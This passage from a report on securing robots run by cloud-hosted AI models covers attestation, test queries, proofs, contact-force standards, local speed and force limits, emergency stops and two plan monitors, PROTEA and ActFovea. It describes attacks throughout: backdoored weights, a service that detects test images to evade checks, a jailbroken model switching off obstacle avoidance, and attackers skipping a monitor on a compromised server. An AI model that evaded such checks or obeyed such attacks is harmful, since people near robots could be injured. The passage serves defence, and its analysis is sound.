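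The software's hash matters because a malicious program could report the right hash for the weights while using different ones. The connection key ties the report to the machine at the other end of the robot's encrypted connection. Without it, a malicious server could forward the robot's request to a legitimate server and send back that server's report.

A company can publish the hash of its weights while keeping the weights secret. The robot's owner can then tell whether the model is the one that an outside laboratory tested, or the one that worked properly yesterday, though not whether it is good.

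Attestation is normally combined with protected execution, which keeps the cloud company's own software from reading or changing the model while it runs. Nvidia's data-centre cards have offered this since the H100. The processor and the card encrypt the data they exchange, which causes most of the slowdown. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports less than 7% extra time for most language-model requests. That would add about 18 milliseconds to a 250-millisecond reply, which would still arrive before a robot with 400 milliseconds of queued movements ran out of them. A robot sends more image data than a typical chatbot user, so its overhead could be higher.

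The protection is weaker against someone who can open the server. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes a device costing under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers used it to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD systems, then used the keys to fake evidence that an Nvidia card was running in protected mode. The attack requires physical access, so it can't be carried out over the internet, but an employee in the data centre might be able to do it.

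Attestation also reports what the server loaded, so a bit that flips in memory an hour later doesn't change the report.

### Test queries and proofs

An owner can test a remote model by sending saved images and instructions for which the correct movements are known. If an altered model answers a fraction $p$ of such requests wrongly, the chance that $n$ tests expose it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

When 1% of replies are wrong, 300 tests detect the change about 95% of the time. The owner can run these tests while the robot is idle. But they are very unlikely to find a backdoor, which changes almost no replies unless a test happens to include the trigger. A dishonest service could also recognise repeated test images and use the correct model only for those.

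*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a statistical version of this idea, comparing many answers from a commercial service with answers from the published model. Of 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave measurably different answers. A model's advertised name is therefore poor evidence of which weights are running, though the differences don't prove sabotage, since compression can also change a model's answers.

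Someone with a trusted copy of the weights can instead recompute a random sample of the robot's real requests on a second machine and compare the outputs. If one request in a hundred is checked and each request covers 0.4 seconds of movement, the first check would come after about 40 seconds on average. The comparison has to tolerate small rounding differences between processors. For models that start from random numbers, such as π0, both machines also need the same starting numbers.

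Cryptographic proofs of computation let someone check a reply without having the weights. The company first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each reply, it can send a proof that those weights produce that reply to that request. If a changed weight altered the reply, the company could not produce a valid proof for it, even if the change happened in memory.

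These proofs are slow to produce. The system in *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. A system that slow would have to become more than 2,000 times faster to produce a proof for every 0.4-second chunk. The proofs are better suited to investigations. If the robot's log holds the request and the reply that preceded an accident, the company could take 15 minutes to prove that its published model gave that reply.

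### Which check catches which corruption

The table assumes that whoever runs a check has the correct hashes, keys or weights. "In storage" and "in transit" refer to the model's files, and "in memory" refers to weights that change after the server loads them.

| Check | In training | In storage | In transit | At loading | In memory | Delay while the robot works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed records of training data | Helps trace it afterwards | No | No | No | No | None |
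| Signed list of file hashes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Minimum version number | No | Old versions only | Old versions only | Old versions only | No | None |
| Numbers-only file format | No | No | No | Prevents hidden code | No | None |
| Backdoor search before use | Some backdoors | Some backdoors | Some backdoors | No | No | None |
| Backdoor monitor during use | Some backdoors | Some backdoors | Some backdoors | Some backdoors | Not tested | Depends on the method; some are too slow |
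| Attestation with protected execution | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Under 7% for most language-model requests |
| Error-correcting memory, repeated checksums | No | No | No | No | Most changes | Up to about 10% for error correction |
| Test queries | No | Large changes | Large changes | Large changes | Large changes | None if the robot is idle |
| Recomputing a sample of replies | No | Often | Often | Often | Often | None, but the result comes later |
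| Cryptographic proof of a reply | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to 15 minutes, so only afterwards |

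## Physical harm, and the limits a robot can enforce itself

If an attacker gets past the encryption, the login and the checks on the model's weights, only the robot's own controller can still stop a harmful movement. It can easily stop an arm from swinging at three metres a second, but it can't detect a danger that doesn't show up in speed or force, such as detergent in a cup of coffee.

### Six ways a robot can hurt someone

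| Harm | What makes it worse | Nearest evidence involving an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Speed and moving mass | Hijacked robot dogs in demonstrations |
| Crushing | Lasting force, with a wall or table behind the person | None; conjecture |
| Dropped or thrown load | Weight, height, heat, chemicals | Laboratory arms with backdoors that opened their grippers |
| Tool used on a person | A sharp edge or heat, even at low speed | A toy knife and a toy hand in a laboratory |
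| Entry into a forbidden area | Who or what is there | A simulated robot that went to the wrong zone |
| Failure to act | How much someone depends on the robot | Altered images that made a VLA stop moving, in research |

Most attack studies count failed tasks, which is a poor measure of harm. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses three tests from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people. Small changes to the camera images caused "critical" violations, where a robot holding a dangerous tool comes too close to a person, in 52% of attempts. They caused "dangerous" violations, where the arm or an object moves too fast, in 67% of attempts, and "risky" violations, where the robot touches something off-limits, in 50%. These rates are averages over two robot models.

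The same paper argues that a robot that only stalls may not have done anything unsafe. That is reasonable for an arm sorting bricks, but not for a robot that is supposed to turn off a stove, because the stove stays on.

### Impact energy: a vacuum and a humanoid

When a robot bumps into someone, the energy that goes into compressing the person's body depends on both masses. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive it as

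$$E = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H}\, v^2$$

where $m_R$ is the effective mass of the robot, $m_H$ that of the body part and $v$ the speed at which they meet. The standards count a standing person's lower leg as 75 kg, the whole body, because the leg can't move out of the way. The robots' masses and speeds below are assumptions.

| | Small vacuum | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4 kg | 70 kg |
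| Speed | 0.3 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Energy of the moving robot | 0.18 J | 79 J |
| Energy that goes into the leg | 0.17 J | 41 J |

The humanoid hits with about 240 times as much energy as the vacuum. Its higher speed accounts for a factor of 25, because energy grows with the square of speed. To hit with the same energy as the vacuum, it would have to slow to about 10 cm a second. The calculation treats the humanoid as a single rigid body, but a real one has joints that would absorb some of the energy.

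A wall behind the person can matter more than either mass. The standards give a forearm an effective mass of 2 kg, so if the same humanoid walks into a forearm that is free to swing away, about 2.2 J goes into the arm. If the arm is against a wall, the energy could approach the full 79 J. A speed that is acceptable in an open hall may therefore be too high in a corridor.

An attacker could injure someone with a robot that is standing still, just by opening its hands to drop a load. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics' Digit 5, a humanoid for warehouses and factories, can repeatedly lift 50 pounds (about 23 kg). If it fell one metre, that load would land with about 220 J of energy, nearly three times that of the walking humanoid in the table.

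### Contact limits in the standards

The limits for robots that may touch people are based on pain. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German accident insurers (DGUV), defines the acceptable strain as either the point where pressure becomes painful or the point where slight injury begins, such as swelling or a small bruise. Researchers in Mainz measured the onset of pain in 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body.

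*Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* reports that the limits for the face, the most sensitive area, are 65 newtons of force and 110 newtons per square centimetre of pressure. Both limits are necessary because the same force produces more pressure on a smaller area. A padded arm pressing with 65 N over 4 cm² exerts about 16 N/cm², but a tool corner with an area of 0.1 cm² would exert 650 N/cm² with the same force. The standards allow at least twice as much for contacts shorter than half a second as for sustained pressure.

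These limits come from ISO/TS 15066, and Zanella and colleagues note that ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for industrial robot applications, includes them unchanged. Its companion, ISO 10218-1:2025, defines a class of weak robots, called Class I. The moving parts of a Class I robot weigh at most 10 kg, its tool moves at no more than 250 mm a second, and it pushes with at most 50 N. The robot must be physically unable to exceed these values, so software limits don't count. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, point out that 50 N is below the pain threshold for every body area studied. They expect most mobile robots to fall into Class II, because the moving base counts toward the weight limit.

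A humanoid that lifts 50 pounds must detect people and keep away from them or stop, because it can't be made too weak to hurt them. Lifting that weight takes more than 220 N, over three times the limit for sustained force on a person's face.

None of this covers robots in the home. ISO 10218-1 excludes household products, medical robots and service robots that deal with the public, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). Humanoids in factories will get their own standard, ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, but it also excludes homes and was still a committee draft in June 2026. Work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so it may not appear until 2028.

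ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a separate draft on contact with machinery of all kinds, allows 0.18 J per square centimetre for the mildest group of impacts. The vacuum would meet that limit with a contact patch of 1 cm², while the humanoid would have to spread its 41 J evenly over a patch about 15 cm by 15 cm.

### Documented injuries, demonstrations and conjecture

No public report up to early December 2026 traces an injury to a remote attack on a language-conditioned robot.

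Robots have killed people without any attacker. On January 25, 1979, during a fault in the automated inventory system at a Ford plant in Michigan, a worker named Robert Williams went to fetch parts by hand, and a robot struck and killed him (Posch, 2026, *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*). Attackers have also remotely taken over home robots, such as Ecovacs vacuums, but the reports describe harassment rather than injuries, and no language model steered those vacuums.

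The most alarming evidence comes from laboratories. In a demonstration by Al Nahian and colleagues, a robot cut a toy hand with a toy knife. One of the researchers later said that "this security threat can be fatal", Koetsier (2026) reports in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*. That is a fair inference about a similar robot with a real knife, but the demonstration put nobody in danger. Attacks in which a robot crushes someone or a whole fleet turns on the people around it remain conjecture.

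The lack of injuries may mostly reflect where the robots work. Digital Journal's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026) says most humanoids work in confined industrial spaces such as car factories and warehouses. There are also few of them, though their number is growing fast. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts shipments at about 2,500 in 2024 and gives a projection of around 82,000 for 2026.

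Investigators might also miss an attack. In Rachman and colleagues' example, a robot that behaves as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes a day. Without signed logs, a malicious movement could easily pass for another mistake. Researchers have paid less attention to attacks than to ordinary accidents. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies, which mostly concern physical safety and discuss cybersecurity less often.

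### How one server flaw could affect many robots

Suppose an operator has 500 humanoids, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous mechanical fault each day. The operator should expect one fault about every 20 days, and staff can deal with them one at a time.

A flaw in a shared policy server breaks this pattern, because all 500 robots take their movements from the same program and the same weights. An intruder could wait until most of the robots were carrying something heavy, then send every robot a harmful chunk within the same second. Outsiders have gained access to thousands of robot vacuums through the makers' servers, but nobody has shown a simultaneous physical attack.

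The intruder could also shut down the server instead of sending harmful movements. All 500 robots would then lose their controller at once, and the result would depend on what each robot does without one. Operators can reduce both dangers by dividing the fleet among several servers with separate keys, and by giving new weights to a few robots before the rest.

### Limits that hold when the cloud is compromised

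A robot's local controller can check every movement, whoever sent it:

$$v \le v_{\max}, \qquad F \le F_{\max}, \qquad d > v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

In these conditions, $v$ is the robot's speed, $F$ is the force, $d$ is the distance to a person or the edge of the permitted workspace, $t$ is the robot's reaction time, and $a$ is how hard it can brake. The last condition means that the robot must always have room to stop. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 3 m/s², a robot moving at 1.5 m/s needs 53 cm to stop, while one moving at 0.25 m/s needs less than 4 cm. The robot needs more room if a person is walking towards it.

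The workspace check would catch a slowly drifting arm only once it reached the boundary.

ISO 10218-1:2025 describes functions of this kind, including speed monitoring, limits on stopping time and distance, and boundaries set in software. For Class II robots, it requires a reliability grade called performance level d. Ferraro and colleagues explain that one way to meet it is to keep the chance of a dangerous failure below 4.43 in 10 million per hour. That is about one failure in 257 years of continuous running. The figure covers only random faults, so it no longer applies if an attacker can switch off the speed limit.

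Hartmann and colleagues describe a new section in the 2025 edition that requires manufacturers to assess cyber threats and, where a threat could create a physical danger, to authenticate users and encrypt communication. The standard also requires checks on safety settings, such as checksums, which catch accidental changes but not those made by a capable attacker.

The limits therefore have to be kept where neither the model nor the network can change them. On the Go2 robot dog, a jailbroken model called a function that turned off obstacle avoidance. A better design is a separate safety controller whose settings only a technician at the machine can change. Digit has one, a simple industrial computer that meets performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

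According to Tangermann, the newest Digit robot, Digit 5, also uses its own cameras and an onboard Nvidia chip to detect people nearby, then moves aside, stops or sits down, depending on the situation. Because the detection runs on the robot, a compromised cloud service can't suppress the warning simply by not sending it. The detector can still fail, since it relies on AI and camera images.

### Stopping, and why freezing can be unsafe

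An emergency stop should work when the network, the cloud and the model have all failed, so the button needs its own circuit to the safety controller. Agility Robotics says in *Built for the Real World* that a remote emergency stop was the only safety-rated protection on its third-generation Digit. The company has since added a button on the robot itself. An attacker can jam a wireless stop button, so the robot should stop if it loses the button's signal.

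Cutting the power at once is the simplest way to stop a robot arm with good brakes, but it would make a humanoid fall over. If a 70 kg humanoid's mass dropped by an average of 70 cm, the fall would release about 480 J, six times the robot's kinetic energy at walking speed. The humanoid Digit instead has a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

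The same problem arises when a robot loses its connection, even though no one has pressed a button. The robot should use its own clock to detect that no valid chunk has arrived in time, then take an action that doesn't require the connection. The right action depends on the situation at that moment, as these invented cases show.

| When the connection drops | If the robot freezes | A safer response |
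|---|---|---|
| A vacuum is crossing a floor | Usually nothing happens | Stop the wheels |
| An arm is pressing a hand against a table | It keeps crushing the hand | Release the force and back away |
| A humanoid is in mid-step | It falls | Finish the step, then sit |
| A robot is standing in a fire exit | It blocks people's way out | Move aside slowly, using its own sensors |
| A robot is heating oil | The oil may catch fire | Turn off the heat |

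Even a sensible safety rule can do harm. ISO 10218-1:2025 requires a robot arm to hold a safe position when the power fails, so that it doesn't drop onto someone. If the arm has already trapped a hand, holding still keeps the hand trapped, so the designer has to provide a way to free the person without power.

An attacker can also exploit the safer responses. By jamming the link, they can make a humanoid sit down whenever they like, just as a forged packet could halt the Raven II. This is still a much smaller problem than a robot that keeps walking after it loses the link.

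### PROTEA: a second model that judges the plan

Speed and force limits don't account for the purpose of a movement. A monitor can check the plan itself, and it works whether a false instruction, a doctored image or a backdoor corrupted the plan. Liu and colleagues warn that large models may be too slow to supervise fast movements, and that a cautious monitor may keep stopping the robot unnecessarily. They want tests to report how often a monitor intervenes and how well the robot recovers, as well as how much harm the monitor prevents.

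*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the judge. The paper's example is a robot that pours bleach into a cup, carries the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it. Each step looks harmless, especially with other chores in between. PROTEA leaves out objects that the plan doesn't involve, then checks the plan one step at a time. For each step, the judge receives the proposed action, the state of the relevant objects and the earlier steps. If the judge approves the action, a second call to the model predicts what it would change, and the judge uses the new state to check the next step.

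To test this, the team started with 750 harmless household plans and wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into them, such as putting paper on a stove and switching the stove on. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. The table compares PROTEA with showing the judge the whole plan at once.

| Judge | Whole plan: harmful plans caught | Whole plan: alarms that were right | PROTEA: harmful plans caught | PROTEA: alarms that were right |
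|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

With PROTEA, the more elaborate method, these three models caught about as many harmful plans but raised more false alarms, for instance when the robot switched on a light for the second time or threw away clean towels. PROTEA did help three other models that were poor at judging whole plans. Llama 3.3 had caught 78.7% of the harmful plans, Mixtral 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7% when given each whole plan at once. All six models are now old, and a current one might not need PROTEA.

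False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real home, where almost every plan is harmless. If harmless and harmful plans were equally common in the test, GPT-4o-mini's whole-plan figures would mean it wrongly flags about one harmless plan in ten. At that rate, in a home where one plan in 1,000 was harmful, the owner would get more than 100 false alarms for every correct one, and would probably switch the monitor off.

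The PROTEA paper gives no figures for delay. Checking a 20-step plan takes about 40 calls to a model, which would add up to 20 seconds if each call took half a second, although the robot could carry out early steps while the judge checked later ones. PROTEA also needs an accurate description of the room and a judge that the attacker can't reach. If the judge runs on the compromised policy server, the attacker can skip it.

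### ActFovea: comparing movement with what the camera sees

A VLA gives no written plan to judge. ActFovea, the monitor by Yu and colleagues, instead uses the arm's joint positions and recent movements to predict where the hand should appear in the next camera image, then compares the prediction with the actual image. It also checks whether each new chunk of actions is smooth and heads in a sensible direction. When it finds a mismatch, it may repair the image, slow the arm, use less of the chunk or stop.

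The table gives π0's success rate in simulated tasks, with ActFovea and with three simpler methods.

| Protection | Pattern laid over the images | Delayed images | Drift added to chunks | No disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 93.0% |
| ActFovea | 90.3% | 86.0% | 90.1% | 93.8% |
| Hold still while images are old | 48.5% | 0.0% | 84.9% | 93.1% |
| Use less of each chunk | 32.4% | 70.7% | 89.9% | 91.7% |
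| Limit and smooth every movement | 30.9% | 70.2% | 70.4% | 82.2% |

Using less of each chunk worked almost as well as ActFovea against drift, and is far simpler. When the delay was constant, a robot that held still whenever its images were old failed every task.

Simply holding the robot still also failed when the attacker froze the camera view completely. This method paused the robot 96.55% of the time but never ended a run, so Yu and colleagues counted every run as unprotected. ActFovea ended all 2,000 runs, on average two small movements after it detected the frozen image. Without ActFovea's stopping procedure, the arm made about 259 more movements.

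The researchers report task success but not a false-alarm rate. Since the success rate didn't fall in runs without a disturbance, false alarms can't have ruined many tasks. The researchers don't say how long each check takes, and some checks require extra calls to the VLA. They also don't guarantee that the arm won't hit anything while it stops.

ActFovea also leaves out the gripper command when it checks a chunk, so a chunk that moves the arm correctly but opens the fingers in mid-air, dropping the cup, could pass that test.

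### The wrong medicine

Limits on speed, force and position would not stop a robot from handing someone the wrong pills, because it can do so slowly, within its workspace and with only a few newtons of force. ActFovea would probably not stop it either, because the camera images would match the arm's movement.

This is a strong objection to relying on physical limits, and PROTEA only partly answers it. In PROTEA's demonstration on a real robot arm, a plan for serving coffee ended with a container of medicine in the bin. The medicine was in a box, so only someone who had followed the earlier steps would know that throwing the box away was harmful. In the tests, the judges missed the loss of important items more often than any other kind of harm, though PROTEA's step-by-step method helped the weaker judges.

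Handing over the wrong medicine is harder still to detect. The judge would need to know who takes which pills, whether they have already had today's dose, and whether the bottle contains what its label says. A robot can get some of this information from outside the model, for example by scanning a barcode and comparing it with a prescription list that the model can't edit. Alternatively, a locked dispenser can release one person's dose at the right time, so the robot never chooses between bottles.

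The same approach works for other harmful actions that look normal. A robot that has no access to the knives can't hand one to a child, whatever its instructions. But each restriction takes away something useful, and a robot with enough of them is no longer general-purpose. For tasks where a mistake could kill someone and no independent check exists, a person should confirm the action.

### Moving the model onto the robot

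Running the model on the robot removes several of these problems. Nobody can intercept movement commands between a data centre and the arm, and the robot still has a controller if its connection is jammed. An intruder in the cloud can't send harmful chunks to 500 robots at once unless they control the server that delivers updates.

However, storing the model on the robot exposes it to anyone with physical access. A thief, a repair technician or a guest with enough time may be able to copy the weights, change them or extract keys. A buyer can also take one robot apart to look for flaws that affect every other robot of that type. Some local attacks don't even require opening the robot. Someone within Bluetooth range could take full control of a Unitree G1, which would have given them access to a model on its main computer.

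Flaws in a robot's own software also take longer to fix, because the maker has to get an update onto every machine, including those that have been switched off for months. DJI, by contrast, fixed its vacuum flaw without asking owners to do anything. Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that some of the robot flaws in the news in early December 2026 had no fix yet. A cloud operator can replace a backdoored model in one place, but a company with the model installed on 10,000 robots may have old copies running for years.

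For a robot heavy enough to hurt someone, network risks are probably worse than local ones, since a local attacker usually reaches one robot at a time. A sensible compromise is to keep the large planner in the cloud and put a smaller model on the robot, so that the robot can at least finish a step, put down what it is holding and sit. The speed limits and the stop circuit should stay separate from both models, because an attacker who corrupts either one can command harmful movements.
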